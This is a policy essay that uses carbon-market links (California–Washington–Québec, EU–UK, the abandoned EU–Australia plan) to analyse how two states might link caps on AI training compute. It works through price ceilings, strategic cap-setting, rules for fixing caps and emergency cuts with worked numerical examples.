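A University of California team modelled the link for Washington's Department of Ecology. In the model, Washington's emissions between 2027 and 2030 were 2.43 per cent higher with the link than without it, and the three partners' combined emissions were 0.46 per cent higher. This is probably because firms in Washington would use banked allowances from the joint market instead of making expensive cuts. The department calls the totals comparable and expects larger cuts in the long run, because steadier prices encourage investment.

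The research firm Greenline Insights gives a more favourable estimate, that linking California and Washington would cut emissions by an extra 45 million tonnes by 2045. The Environmental Defense Fund cites this estimate, according to the Los Angeles Times. The two studies cover different periods, so both could be right. But trade under fixed caps does not by itself cut total emissions. Emissions would fall further only if governments issued fewer allowances than they otherwise would, or if firms left more of them unused.

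To join, Washington had to give up some of its price controls. It suspended a rule that would have withheld allowances whenever an auction was about to close below a set price, because neither partner had such a rule. Its legislature had lowered the ceiling price to $80 for 2026 and 2027 to help firms, but it allowed the department to raise the ceiling again to match California's. In *Washington Governor Bob Ferguson and California Governor Gavin Newsom take next steps* (2026), the Washington Governor's Office announced on 23 September that the state had finished changing its rules.

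California and Québec were revising their own systems at the same time, for reasons unrelated to Washington. California's new rules, in force since 1 September, remove about 118 million allowances from the caps for 2027 to 2030. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), which runs the market, estimates that allowances will average about $68, compared with $44 under the old rules. Cullenward questions whether the final package will result in any net removal of allowances. If CARB is right, Washington may be joining just before prices rise.

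California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made the four findings about Washington on 21 September, less than three weeks after CARB requested them (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces key step forward in California plan*, 2026). In *Washington nears final step in joining California-Quebec carbon market*, Ford (2026) calls this California's next-to-last step. CARB still has to pass a regulation accepting Washington's allowances. In Québec, the National Assembly must approve the agreement and the government must issue an order.

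The three governments aim to open the link in 2027. Jones Day reports that market commentators consider the second half of 2027 or early 2028 more realistic, and says elections in Québec in October 2026 and California in November could delay the link. Québec's newly elected assembly would decide whether to approve it, while CARB would probably finish its work under Newsom's successor, who takes office in January 2027.

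A lawsuit adds to the uncertainty. The environmental group Communities for Better Environment argues in its *Verified Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2026) that CARB adopted its new rules without properly studying the harm from further support for polluting industries. The suit challenges California's rules, not the link, but if the group wins, California might have to reopen rules that Washington has just matched.

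### How price controls spread

Any partner in a link can change the price for all of them, even with a rule that covers only its own allowances. Suppose that state A in the two-state example refuses to sell compute allowances for less than 60, while B has no floor. At a price of 60, firms in the two states want 90 allowances. B sells all 40 of its allowances, while A sells 50 and keeps 10. The price in both states rises from 50 to 60. A's revenue stays at 3,000, but B's rises from 2,000 to 2,400 because A held back allowances. A joint auction with one floor can avoid this if each government takes back unsold allowances in proportion to what it offered.

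The effects of a reserve spread across the link in a similar way. Suppose A has 10 spare allowances that it will sell when the price reaches 55. Demand in B then rises by 10 units at every price, enough to push the joint price from 50 to 60. A sells 5 allowances from its reserve and holds the price at 55. It has used half its reserve on a shock that began in B, and has only 5 allowances left for a shock at home.

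A price ceiling can do more damage because it may add to the total supply. Washington has both a reserve and a ceiling to protect against high prices. The reserve contains allowances that the state set aside from under the cap. If it runs out, the department must sell firms as many "price ceiling units" as they need to meet their obligations, and these units are additional to the cap. The first such sale could take place in October 2027.

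Only firms with obligations can buy these ceiling units, and they cannot resell them, but a lower ceiling in Washington would still have affected prices in California and Québec. If the state had joined with a ceiling of $80 and the joint price had risen to $90, its firms could have bought ceiling units for their own emissions and sold their ordinary allowances to Californians. The lower ceiling would have held the price down for all three partners until Washington's firms ran out of ordinary allowances to sell. The Department of Ecology and its counterparts concluded that consistent ceilings were essential.

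### A ceiling price beside a safety limit

Suppose two states cap compute for different reasons. State A does so for safety, and agrees to link with State B because it expects the joint total to stay at 100 units. State B mainly wants to encourage efficiency and has promised its firms that an allowance will never cost more than 40. If the price reaches 40, State B sells as many extra allowances as firms want.

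While the markets are separate, B's price is 20 and its ceiling of 40 has no effect. The link would raise the price to 50, so B's government starts selling extra allowances at 40. The surge in the last row is a 30-unit rise in A's demand at every price.

| | Used in A | Used in B | Total | Extra allowances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate markets | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0 |
| Linked, no ceiling | 75 | 25 | 100 | 0 |
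| Linked, ceiling of 40 in B | 80 | 30 | 110 | 10 |
| The same, after a surge in A | 110 | 30 | 140 | 40 |

Without the link, the surge would have raised the price in A to 140 and kept computation there at 60 units. With the link, firms in A use 110 units and B doubles the number of allowances it issues. A's safety limit in effect becomes a tax of 40 per unit, and B's government collects 1,600 from the extra allowances.

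B could copy Washington and sell ceiling allowances only to its own firms, for their own use. After the surge, those firms would cover all 30 of their units with ceiling allowances and sell their 40 ordinary ones to A. The total would be 130 instead of 140, which still exceeds the limit.

Washington must also use the revenue from ceiling units to cut emissions by an equal number of tonnes, though it has not yet decided where to find those cuts. This remedy works for carbon because a government can pay for cuts outside the capped industries, and a later cut can largely make up for an earlier tonne. A compute regulator could not undo a dangerous training run by paying another company to run fewer chips. Buying back 10 allowances would not help B either, because the price would start to rise above 40 and firms would buy 10 more from the government.

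Subtracting the extra allowances from B's next cap looks more promising. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues estimate, 10 allowances used next year would support as much capability as 30 today. By that measure, repaying one for one would more than make up for the extra computation. But the extra training would still happen a year sooner. The smaller cap would also make the price more likely to reach the ceiling again next year, and if B kept borrowing, it would never repay the extra allowances.

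If A's cap is a safety limit, B has to replace its open-ended price ceiling with a reserve of allowances set aside from within the cap. B's firms would then lose their guarantee against high prices, since any reserve can run out.

### Which rules must match

The rules most in need of matching are those that affect how many allowances firms can use or when they have to surrender them.

| Rule | Must it match in a compute link? | Reason |
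|---|---|---|
| What one allowance permits | Yes | Otherwise trade changes total computation |
| Ceilings and reserves | Yes | The more generous rule supplies both states |
| Penalties | Yes, if paying one cancels the debt | The fine acts as a ceiling price |
| Banking and surrender deadlines | Yes | Firms use the more lenient rule |
| Limits on holdings | Yes | A company could build up a position across both states |
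| Floor price | Preferably | One state could profit from the other's restraint |
| Outside credits | The standard, but not the permitted share | The weaker standard adds supply in both states |
| Free allocation | No, if it comes from under the cap | It mainly decides who pays |
| Currency and use of revenue | No | Neither changes the number of allowances |

Penalties are easy to overlook when matching rules. In the EU, a firm that surrenders too few allowances pays a fine and still owes the missing ones. If state B charged only a fine of 40 per missing allowance, its firms could sell their allowances to A whenever the price was above 40 and pay the fine instead. The fine would act as a price ceiling, with no limit on how many allowances firms could fail to surrender.

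Deadlines can have a similar effect. California's new rules let certain independent refineries postpone surrendering allowances from November 2027 to November 2029. Jones Day notes that this frees allowances they would otherwise have to hold. Others can use these in the meantime, so the delay temporarily increases supply across the whole linked market. A government that gave a struggling AI developer extra time to surrender its compute allowances would likewise increase supply in its partner's market.

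The partners also need the same definition of a company when they limit holdings. California now groups firms that share information about their market positions or use the same commodity trading adviser, and applies one limit to the group. CARB estimates that this will force a one-time release of about 23 million allowances. In AI, the hard case would be a cloud company that part-owns a developer and sells it computing time. If A counted the two companies as one buyer and B counted them separately, the companies could keep their excess allowances in accounts under B's rules.

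California, Québec and Washington have not fully matched their rules on offset credits. Each sets its own limit on the share of a firm's obligation that these credits may cover, and their standards for forest projects differ. CATF, an environmental group, warned Washington's Department of Ecology that credits issued under its partners' weaker forest standards could make the state's emission limits harder to meet. Linked compute systems might have the same problem if they gave credits for scrapping old chips, because a country with lax checks could issue credits for chips that were already broken.

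Linked governments can have different rules for free allocation without raising the total number of allowances, but the differences may still cause trouble between them. A company that receives free allowances in B can sell them at the joint price and spend the money competing with a company in A that had to buy its own. Steelmakers complain about such advantages, and AI developers whose governments see them as strategic assets would probably complain more.

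## Who sets the caps in a linked market

Matching rules can stop a link from adding allowances by accident, but a government can still add them deliberately by raising its cap. The economic case for linking assumed that each state would keep its earlier cap, 60 units in state A and 40 in state B. But a link changes what an extra allowance is worth to the government that issues it, so a government may change a cap that made sense before the link.

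### Why a seller issues more

Suppose B raises its cap from 40 to 50. If the markets are separate, the price in B falls from 20 to zero, and the ten extra units are worth 100 to B's firms. If the markets are linked, the joint price falls from 50 to 40. Firms in B use 30 units, worth 2,100 to them, and sell the other 20 allowances to A for 800. B's total from use and sales rises from 2,625 to 2,900, a gain of 275.

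B also has to consider the harm from more computation, which is why it has a cap. Suppose each government originally set its cap where the last unit was worth as much to its firms as the harm the government expected from it. B's cap of 40 then implies a harm to B of 20 per unit, and A's cap of 60 implies a harm to A of 80, wherever the computation takes place. Ten more units would do 200 in harm to B, so raising its cap by that much would leave B 100 worse off overall without the link but 75 better off with it.

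*International emissions trading with endogenous allowance choices* (Helm, 2003) compares the caps that governments choose independently when firms can trade carbon allowances across borders with those they choose when firms cannot. A country that worries less about pollution may issue more allowances if it can sell them, while a country that worries more usually issues fewer. Trading makes cuts cheaper, but because it also changes the caps, it does not necessarily reduce pollution.

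The two-state example shows why the two governments move in opposite directions. Let $K_B$ be B's cap, $q_B$ the number of units its firms use, $P$ the joint price and $h_B$ the harm to B from each unit. Each extra allowance lowers the joint price by 1, so issuing one more changes B's position by about

$$P - (K_B - q_B) - h_B$$

When B issues one more allowance, it earns the allowance's price, loses 1 on each of the $K_B - q_B$ allowances it sells, and suffers the harm. At a cap of 40, its net gain is 50 − 15 − 20 = 15, so B issues more. At 50 the net gain is zero, so B stops there if A keeps its cap at 60. A is a buyer, so an extra allowance saves it 15 on imports, but its harm of 80 exceeds that saving plus the price of 50. A therefore gains by issuing fewer allowances and buying more from B.

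The table gives each state's position after subtracting the harm it suffers from computation in both states. In the last row, each government has chosen the best cap for itself given the other's choice.

| | A's cap | B's cap | Price | A's position | B's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate markets | 60 | 40 | 80 and 20 | 400 | 400 |
| Linked, caps unchanged | 60 | 40 | 50 | 625 | 625 |
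| Linked, B issues more | 60 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 700 |
| Linked, both choose freely | 45 | 55 | 50 | −125 | 1,375 |

If B issues just ten extra allowances, it wipes out the joint gain from linking, and the two states together end up with 700, less than the 800 they had with separate markets. If A responds by cutting its own cap, total computation returns to 100 units, but A now buys 30 allowances a year from B for 1,500, twice the original payment. (The total returns to exactly 100 only because the demand curves are straight lines with the same slope and the harm per unit is constant.) *International emissions trading with endogenous taxes* (Godal and Holtsmark, 2010) reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion about carbon: when countries choose their quotas strategically, a permit market may flourish but will mainly redistribute income, and emissions will be no lower than if countries had never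 cooperated.

A would be better off refusing such a link, since it had 400 with separate markets. Helm notes that if every country must approve a trading system, the countries may not agree to trade.

*A Note on International Emissions Trading with Endogenous Allowance Choices* (D'Amato and Valentini, 2011) extends Helm's model to governments that set their caps together. In the example, the combined harm from a unit is 100, so the best joint cap is 50 allowances. At the resulting price of 100, firms in A would use all 50 and firms in B would do no computing. Both states would still be better off than with separate markets if B received between 14 and 31 of the allowances to sell. But a government that regards AI as a strategic industry is unlikely to accept payment for giving it up. D'Amato and Valentini find that joint decisions give higher welfare and a cleaner environment, but that some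 countries might not consent to them. In some cases, no redistribution of permits would win their consent.

### Reasons to keep a cap low

Helm treats cap-setting as a single decision, but linked governments deal with each other for years. If B issues ten extra allowances and A then ends the link, B gains 75 once and loses 225 in every later year. Only a government that cared very little about the future would accept that. A's threat to end the link is also believable, because once B has raised its cap, A has 400 without the link and nothing with it.

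But the threat depends on A's government taking the harm seriously. Companies in A that buy all their allowances gain 775 when the price falls from 50 to 40, so they would lobby to stay in the link. B might also think a year of extra computation could give it a lasting lead in AI, and then losing the link later would matter little. Governments in linked carbon markets don't have this worry, because emitting more for a year gives no one a permanent advantage.

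National targets also discourage governments from issuing extra allowances. If a country has promised to limit its emissions and accounts for allowances sold abroad, issuing and selling extra ones makes its target harder to meet. Britain's carbon market, for example, has to fit the legally binding carbon budgets that the government sets under the Climate Change Act. But governments also negotiate their targets, and a generous target gives them a surplus to sell. Russia's quota under the Kyoto Protocol equalled its 1990 emissions, although its economy had since shrunk so much that it was emitting far less. No country has a national target for computation, so two linked states would have to create one.

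The most direct remedy is to write the caps, or a rule that determines them, into the agreement. The EU and the United Kingdom appear to have done this in their agreement of 20 November 2026.

### The EU–UK agreement

Britain has run its own carbon market since 2021, after leaving the EU's. Britain and the EU decided in May 2025 to seek a link. The EU's member states approved a negotiating mandate in November 2025 and talks began early in 2026, according to Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt, 2026). The talks took less than a year, compared with five years for the Swiss treaty. Negotiators had an easier starting point because the UK's market is "very similar in design" to the EU's (UK in a Changing Europe, 2025).

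The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK-EU ETS linking agreement* (2026), an explainer for British businesses, says the link is planned to start on 1 January 2028. The two systems will remain separate, but each will accept the other's allowances. Firms will first be able to use either system's allowances for their 2027 emissions, which they must cover by 30 September 2028. Business Quarter's *UK–EU carbon agreement targets industrial export costs* (2026) adds that Swiss allowances will also count in Britain because Switzerland's system is linked to the EU's.

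The UK, like B, has the cheaper allowances. *What are the UK and EU carbon markets* (2026), a news explainer, put the price of EU allowances at about €82 on the day of the summit, and the Irish Times' *What's in the EU-UK reset deal?* (2026) put British ones €10 lower. A small seller is also more tempted than B in the example to issue extra allowances, because they hardly affect the joint price. If Britain could issue a million extra allowances after linking, it would earn nearly the full price on each, and most of the climate damage would fall on other countries.

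The EU raised the issue of Britain's cap early. Carbon Pulse's *UK emissions cap to feature in ETS linking talks with EU* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the initial deal of May 2025 had opened the cap to negotiation. According to ICAP's summary of that deal, British climate law would still guide the UK's cap, but the cap had to be at least as ambitious as the EU's. The two sides could still disagree about whether a cap meets that standard, since their economies have different industries and different amounts of pollution left to cut.

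Shortly before the summit, Bloomberg reported in an article carried by Mint that the EU would recognise Britain's own caps from 2028 to 2030. From 2031, a ratio would limit the allowances Britain issues each year to 7.1 per cent of the number the EU issues. Bloomberg's figures came from unnamed people with knowledge of the talks, and the British government published its explainer before the legal text, so the final terms may differ.

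If the EU issued 1,000 million allowances in a year, Britain's limit would be 71 million. If the EU cut its issuance to 900 million, Britain's limit would fall to about 64 million. The ratio removes for Britain the incentive that Helm describes, but not for the EU, which can still change its own issuance and with it Britain's limit. Britain could issue fewer allowances than its limit. Under the May 2025 deal, as quoted by Argus Media, a link "should not constrain" either side from pursuing "higher environmental ambition".

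Bloomberg also reported that Britain would create a reserve like the EU's, starting with at least 29.5 million allowances. Before 2030, the two sides would decide on changes to ensure that Britain's reserve was at least 6.7 per cent of the size of the EU's reserve in 2029.

The second ratio would expose Britain to decisions about the EU's reserve. The EU permanently cancels any allowances in its reserve above a threshold. In October, the EU's lawmakers provisionally agreed to raise this threshold from 400 million to 700 million (Kefeli 2026, *EU agrees to raise ETS market stability reserve allowance threshold*). If the EU's reserve were at the threshold in 2029, Britain would need about 27 million allowances under the old rule and 47 million under the new one. Britain's starting reserve would cover the first amount but fall about 17 million short of the second.

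### Following another government's rules

The cap is one part of Britain's broader commitment to dynamic alignment, under which it has to keep changing its carbon-market rules as the EU changes its own. CAPA's *EU and UK finalise negotiations to link emissions trading systems* (2026) quotes the European Commission's climate department as saying "the same set of climate rules related to emissions trading" will apply on both sides. Britain will also drop its auction floor price when the link starts.

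In return for following EU rules, Britain gets what the department calls "decision-shaping rights". The May 2025 deal offered it involvement in the early stages of EU policymaking, but as a non-member it can comment on draft laws without voting on them. The Irish Times reports that the whole summit package, which also covers food standards and a youth exchange scheme, almost collapsed over Britain's influence on new EU laws that it will have to apply.

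Switzerland accepted a looser arrangement. If the EU passes a stricter law, Switzerland can refuse in the Joint Committee to update the treaty's criteria, though it risks losing the link. Britain will also have a joint committee with the EU, but according to Bloomberg the draft deal obliged Britain to integrate European rules into its own law.

Dispute settlement differs in the same way. Neither side's courts have final authority over the Swiss treaty. For the British link, the May 2025 deal provided for independent arbitration, with the EU's Court of Justice as the final authority on questions of EU law. UK in a Changing Europe describes the court's expected role as limited, but rules copied from EU law are likely to raise many such questions.

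Two AI powers could not easily copy this arrangement. Suppose B had to adopt every change A made to its compute rules. A could decide to count operations double in a format its own companies rarely used, and B's developers would then need more allowances without a vote in B's parliament. A could also raise both states' caps. Britain ran similar rules as an EU member, and its carbon market is reportedly about one-fourteenth the size of the EU's. Neither would be true of two rivals of similar size.

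### What Britain gets for giving way

Britain agreed to link its carbon market with the EU's largely because of the EU's carbon border charge, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Since January 2026, the EU has charged importers for the emissions from making certain goods, including steel, aluminium, cement and fertilisers, so that foreign producers do not gain from weaker climate rules. The British government says the charge covers British exports worth £6.5 billion. Energy UK, an industry group, estimates that linking could save British industry around £800 million a year.

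The agreement does not automatically exempt British goods from the EU's border charge. According to Bloomberg, EU law allows the EU to add Britain to a list of exempt countries once Britain has a full link with the EU's carbon market and an effective carbon price without preferential rebates. The second condition explains why Britain also has to follow the EU on free allowances, even though their distribution does not affect the cap. Britain intends to phase out free allowances for goods covered by the border charge from 2028, on the EU's timetable with some adaptations. Some inefficient plants will have to submit climate neutrality plans by 30 June 2028 or risk losing 20 per cent of their free allowances in each year from 2028 to 2030.

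Britain will also grant its exemption first. SteelOrbis' *UK plans CBAM exemptions for EU, EEA and Switzerland from January 2027* (2026) reports that the government plans to exempt European goods from its border charge when the charge begins in January 2027. The EU will exempt British goods only once the link is operating, which is planned for a year later. The EU therefore keeps its main inducement until Britain has done most of the work of linking.

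Linking would make allowances more expensive for British firms, at least at first. Weighting the two November prices by the 7.1 per cent ratio gives a joint price of about €81. British firms would pay roughly 13 per cent more than before, while the price for EU firms would fall by less than 1 per cent. The chemicals company Ineos warned that linking would raise costs for British businesses in the short term. McDougall, a minister making the government's case in *'Pollution has a price'*, argues that British prices were forecast to rise above the EU's later this decade, so the link will lower them in the long run. Ineos and McDougall could both be right. If the forecast is correct, Britain would also go from selling allowances to buying them, and would have less reason to issue more.

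A small inducement can be enough to prevent strategic cap-setting. In the two-state example, B gains 75 a year by raising its cap from 40 to 50 while A stays at 60. A could charge a levy on AI services from B and exempt them only while B kept its cap at 40. This would remove B's reason to raise its cap if the exemption were worth more than 75 a year to B. A would have to apply the levy as soon as B raised its cap, even if A's own companies depended on those services.

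### Chips as the inducement

States with compute caps might offer access to advanced chips instead. In 2025, Haydn Belfield, who studies compute governance, proposed a Secure Chips Agreement that would let states import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their domestic AI regulation. Because so few companies make these chips, the governments that control their exports could exclude a country much more completely than the EU can with a charge on steel. A British steelmaker that faces the border charge can still sell to Germany or elsewhere, whereas a developer without chips cannot train a large model.

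A border charge is easier to restore, though, because the EU could charge the next shipment of steel if Britain broke the agreement. Chips already delivered keep working for years, and their owner can use them to break the cap. The supplier's leverage would depend on how fast its partner wanted to grow. If both caps quadrupled every year, as Plan A's limit allows, the chips already installed would cover only a quarter of the following year's computation, so a partner that relied on imports would still need the supplier. If the caps were constant, the partner could manage without new chips for some time.

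Chip access also increases demand for computation, which the agreement limits. Suppose new chips led firms in B to want ten more units of computation at every price. Total computation would stay at 100 units, but the joint price would rise from 50 to 60, and B's government would gain more from issuing extra allowances. The supplier could prevent B from using extra allowances at home by limiting chip exports to what B's cap permits, but B could still sell them to companies in A.

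The inducement works best when a state that makes chips, or controls their export, offers it to one that has to import them. The United States could offer it to many smaller partners. A rival that made enough of its own chips would have little reason to accept another government's rules to get more. Similarly, a country that sold no steel or cement to Europe would gain nothing from an exemption from the border charge.

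### Four ways to fix two caps

States A and B could choose among at least four rules for their caps.

**Equal caps** are the simplest to explain, and they appeal to rivals who want parity. In the example, each state would issue 50 allowances. A would refuse, because its position after subtracting harm would be 125, compared with 400 in separate markets. Both states might accept equal caps at some lower total. But equal caps do not produce equal computation in a linked market, because A's firms value computation more and would still use 75 of the 100 units.

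**Fixed shares** keep the caps in a constant ratio, such as 60 to 40. If the ratio is exact, B can issue ten more allowances only if A issues fifteen more. B would then lose 469 instead of gaining 75, because the price would fall to 25 and B would suffer the harm from 25 extra units. Cutting the total from 100 to 90, by contrast, would improve A's position by 315 and B's by 135. Fixed shares therefore give two governments with different worries a common interest in a tighter total. The ratio itself would still be hard to negotiate, since each allowance moved from A's share to B's transfers 50 a year at the original joint price.

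Under the reported EU–UK rule, the EU sets its own cap and the UK's cap follows from it. If two states each refused to follow the other's cap, they would have to agree on a total before either could apply its share.

**A common rate of reduction** keeps the starting caps and cuts both by the same percentage each year. This also preserves the ratio between them, but rewards a state for raising its cap just before the rule begins. If B moves from 40 to 50 in the reference year and both caps then fall by 10 per cent a year, B has 36 allowances after three years instead of 29. The increase would cost B 100 in the last year before the link, and B would recover this within two years of linking. The partners could prevent this by choosing a past reference year, such as the year before talks began. The same problem arises if the caps rise at a common rate, which is more likely for compute.

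**Joint approval of any increase** lets each state lower its cap alone but raise it only with the other's consent. A would refuse to let B go from 40 to 50, because A would fall from 625 to zero. A could still cut its own cap to 50, which would leave A better off by 75 and B by 375. The rule therefore blocks the increases in computation in Helm's result but still allows the reductions.

| Rule | Starting caps | Can B issue ten more? | Who can lower the total? |
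|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 and 40 | Yes, and it gains 75 | Either state |
| Equal caps | 50 and 50 | Only if A also issues ten more | Both together |
| Fixed shares | 60 and 40 | Only if A issues fifteen more | Both together, or a leading state |
| Common rate of reduction | 60 and 40 | Only before the reference year | Both together, by changing the rate |
| Joint approval of increases | 60 and 40 | Only with A's consent | Either state |

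For two states that each refuse to follow the other's rules, joint approval looks like the best of the four. Neither has to copy the other's laws, and neither can be outvoted. However, a veto would freeze both caps at their starting level. That might suit governments determined to stop the growth of AI, but under most compute proposals, caps are expected to rise. If A could veto any growth in B's cap, it could demand unrelated concessions every year, and B could do the same to A.

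The two states could avoid most of these disputes by writing a schedule of caps for several years into the agreement. Joint approval would then apply only to caps above the schedule. If the schedule kept the ratio between their caps constant, they would also share an interest in restraint, as they would under fixed shares, at least when they negotiated the next schedule. They would have to agree on the ratio once, at the start, and they might fail to do so.

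Whichever rule they chose would have to cover how each state counts computation as well as the number of allowances. If B stopped counting the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, its cap would still be 40 allowances, but they might permit as much computation as 80 did before. The veto should therefore apply to any change in definitions, exemptions or conversion rates that lets an allowance cover more computation. In the EU–UK agreement, dynamic alignment guards against such changes by keeping the rules the same on both sides. States that reject it would need another way to catch them.

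### Tightening in an emergency

Carbon caps can wait for ordinary lawmaking because a delay of a few months hardly affects the climate. The October deal on the EU's reserve still had to be endorsed by both lawmaking bodies, legally revised and formally adopted. But a compute regulator might learn within a week that a new kind of training run was dangerous, and want to cut the cap by 30 per cent at once.

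Under joint approval, A could do this alone by lowering its own cap from 60 to 30. The joint price would rise from 50 to 80, and A's firms would have to buy 30 allowances from B for 2,400. Before counting the harm avoided, A would lose 2,625 and B would gain 675. B would therefore have reason to let A act first, even if B agreed about the danger. If both cut their caps by 30 per cent instead, to 42 and 28, A would lose 1,665 and B would lose 285.

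The two states would be more likely to agree on an equal percentage cut before they knew which of them would call for it. Their agreement could let either government declare an emergency and reduce both caps by the same percentage for, say, 60 days, after which the cut would lapse unless both confirmed it. To discourage false alarms, the agreement could require the government that called for the cut to show its evidence to inspectors both states trusted, and could also bar it from calling another for a year.

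This procedure still conflicts with each state's wish to control its own cap, because B would have to accept A's judgment for two months. A government unwilling to accept even that could keep the right to refuse, but A would then have to act alone and pay B for doing so.

Lower caps would also act too slowly to stop a run already under way. With a surrender deadline like the EU's, a developer could start a dangerous run in January and not have to surrender any allowances for it for 20 months. It might also have banked enough allowances to cover the run. An emergency clause would therefore need to let regulators in both states halt specified runs directly, whatever allowances the developer held. The market could at most help each regulator identify which runs to stop, if developers had to surrender allowances before starting a large run.

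## The abandoned link between the EU and Australia

Rules for setting two caps are useful only if both markets last until the link opens. In August 2012, Australia and the European Commission announced that they would link their carbon markets. Australia abolished its market in July 2014, before any firm had used a foreign allowance under the plan. By then, the plan had lowered the carbon price and revenue that the Australian government expected.

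### A link in two stages

Australia's market opened on 1 July 2012, eight weeks before the announcement. For the first three years it would work much like a tax, because firms could buy as many permits as they needed at a price fixed by law. The price was A$23 a tonne in the first year, A$24.15 in the second and A$25.40 in the third. From July 2015 the government would cap the number of permits and let the market set the price.

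The joint announcement, reprinted by Mondo Visione as *Australia And European Commission Agree On Pathway Towards Fully Linking Emissions Trading* (2012), set out two stages. From 1 July 2015, Australian firms would be able to surrender EU allowances under the Australian scheme, but European firms would not be able to use Australian ones. By 1 July 2018 at the latest, each side would accept the other's allowances. The two sides confirmed this in an exchange of letters. A treaty due by mid-2015 was to settle several of the hardest questions, including how to monitor emissions, which outside credits to accept and how to protect industries at risk of carbon leakage.

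The one-way stage exposed Europe to little risk, because an Australian plant that under-reported its emissions would buy too few EU allowances but could not put unsound permits into the European market. The EU set a higher standard for the second stage. Its negotiating directives, declassified as the Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Decision authorising the Commission to open negotiations* (2014), called for an absolute cap, coverage of the same industries and gases, and a "fully comparable monitoring system".

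The one-way stage didn't need connected registries. *Bills Digest no. 37 2012–13*, a briefing for Australia's parliament, describes a substitute in which the Australian regulator would open an account in the foreign registry, take allowances out of circulation there and issue matching units in Australia (Swoboda, Tomaras and Talberg 2012).

### What Australia gave up

Australia had planned a floor price for its first three years of trading, starting at A$15 in 2015–16 and reaching A$17.05 in 2017–18. A fee on foreign units would have helped enforce it. A firm that surrendered a foreign credit bought for A$10 would have paid the government another A$5. Without the fee, firms could have imported credits priced below the floor, and the government would have struggled to sell its own permits. Australia agreed to drop both the floor and the fee.

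Australia also tightened its limit on credits from Kyoto Protocol projects. Firms could still use foreign units for up to half of their emissions, but Kyoto credits could now cover only 12.5 per cent. In October 2012 these credits cost about A$2, while EU allowances cost about A$10. The Australian Government's *Interim Partial (One-Way) Link Between the Australian Emissions Trading Scheme (ETS)* (2012), an assessment of the plan, forecast that firms would want more foreign units than the Kyoto limit allowed. Some would therefore have to buy EU allowances, and Australian permits would trade at the same price as those allowances.

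At the October prices, a firm emitting 100,000 tonnes would spend A$25,000 on Kyoto credits to cover 12,500 of them and A$875,000 on EU allowances or Australian permits to cover the rest. Its average cost would be A$9 a tonne, but cutting one more tonne would save it A$10. The EU price would therefore determine which cuts were worth making in Australia.

Officially, Australia dropped the price floor to simplify the path to the two-way link. But the floor was due to cover only the three years to June 2018, and the two-way link could start as late as 1 July 2018. Unless the two-way link started early, Australia could have kept the floor throughout the one-way stage.

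Domestic politics is a better explanation. Swoboda and colleagues call the package "essentially a political compromise". The price floor required further regulations, and Rob Oakeshott, an independent whose vote the government needed, no longer supported it. The Greens had insisted on the floor to keep cheap Kyoto credits from setting the price, but gave it up in return for the EU link and the tighter Kyoto limit. The lower house passed the linking bill in October 2012 by 71 votes to 68.

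### A lower price before any trade

Australian budgets had assumed a carbon price of about A$29 in 2015–16. Greg Combet, the minister responsible, stood by that forecast when he announced the link, although EU allowances already cost about a third as much, according to Eco-Business' *Australia scraps carbon floor price, agrees to EU link*.

The EU price then fell further because firms held too many allowances after the recession. The European Commission proposed delaying some auctions, but the European Parliament rejected the plan in April 2013 by 19 votes. The Irish Times' *Carbon prices fall to record low as MEPs vote against intervention* reported that the price dropped by about 40 per cent to €2.63, roughly A$3.30. At the time, Australian firms were paying A$23 a tonne.

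The following month, Australia's government more than halved its forecast for 2015–16. It revised the forecasts again in August, after deciding to start trading a year early. Swoboda and Talberg's *Carbon scheme adjustments* gives the earlier figures, and the Australian Treasury's *Appendix E* gives the August ones.

| Price per tonne (A$) | 2014–15 | 2015–16 | 2016–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fixed price, then forecast | 25.40 | 29.23 | 31.18 |
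| Planned floor | – | 15.00 | 16.00 |
| Budget, May 2013 | 25.40 | 12.10 | 18.60 |
| Revised forecast, August 2013 | 6.20 | 12.50 | 18.90 |

Even the lower forecasts were optimistic. The Treasury took a starting price of A$6.20 from the futures market and assumed it would rise in a straight line to A$38 in 2019–20, a figure from modelling published in 2011. This assumed sixfold rise over five years accounted for about half of the A$12.50 forecast for 2015–16.

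The expected fall in the carbon price could not affect what firms paid in 2013, because the law fixed that price, but it did reduce the government's expected revenue. Swoboda and Talberg put the expected carbon revenue for 2015–16 at A$10.6 billion before the May revision and A$4.6 billion after it. Nearly A$3 billion of the loss cancelled out, because the permits the government planned to give away were also worth less. The government also postponed a tax cut worth about A$1.5 billion over two years and trimmed climate programmes, but it was still about A$1.5 billion worse off in 2015–16.

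The link caused only part of this gap. Eco-Business' *Carbon tax revenue could fall into $3bn black hole* reported in May 2012, before the link was announced, that revenue would fall more than A$3 billion short if permits sold at the A$15 floor. With cheap Kyoto credits available for half of a firm's emissions, a price near the floor was quite possible. Assuming permits would otherwise have sold at the floor, the link and the loss of the floor account for A$2.90 of the A$17.13 cut in the 2015–16 forecast, about a sixth. If the price had instead stayed at A$6, they would account for about two-fifths of the fall.

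However, the price floor might not have survived even without the link. The Climate Institute, an environmental group, told a Senate committee that the Australian price "would have crashed" with neither a floor nor a Kyoto limit. Compared with that outcome, the link might have raised the price.

In July 2013 the government presented the low price as a benefit. According to Hawker Britton's *Emissions Trading Scheme to commence 1 July 2014* (2013), Prime Minister Kevin Rudd announced on 16 July that trading would begin a year early, which would lower the 2014–15 price from A$25.40 to about A$6. The Australian Government's *Investing in Australia's Future* attributed the difference to the EU link and estimated that the average household would save A$380 that year. Parliament did not pass the change before the election.

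### The election and the repeal

The opposition coalition, led by Tony Abbott, promised to abolish the carbon price and won the election on 7 September 2013. The Senate rejected its first repeal bills in March 2014. New senators took their seats in July, and parliament passed the repeal on 17 July, backdated to 1 July. The repeal therefore took effect a year before the one-way stage was originally due to begin.

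Domestic opposition to carbon pricing is the simplest explanation for abandoning the link, and the timing supports it. Before parliament debated the link, the Liberal Party, the larger partner in the opposition coalition, had said it intended to repeal the carbon pricing law. It campaigned against the fixed price that firms were already paying, not the one Europe would set later. The opposition did not soften when the government offered to replace a price of A$25.40 with one of about A$6. Joe Hockey, its economic spokesman, complained that Rudd had not "terminated" the tax as promised (SBS News' *PEFO gives updated carbon price outlook*).

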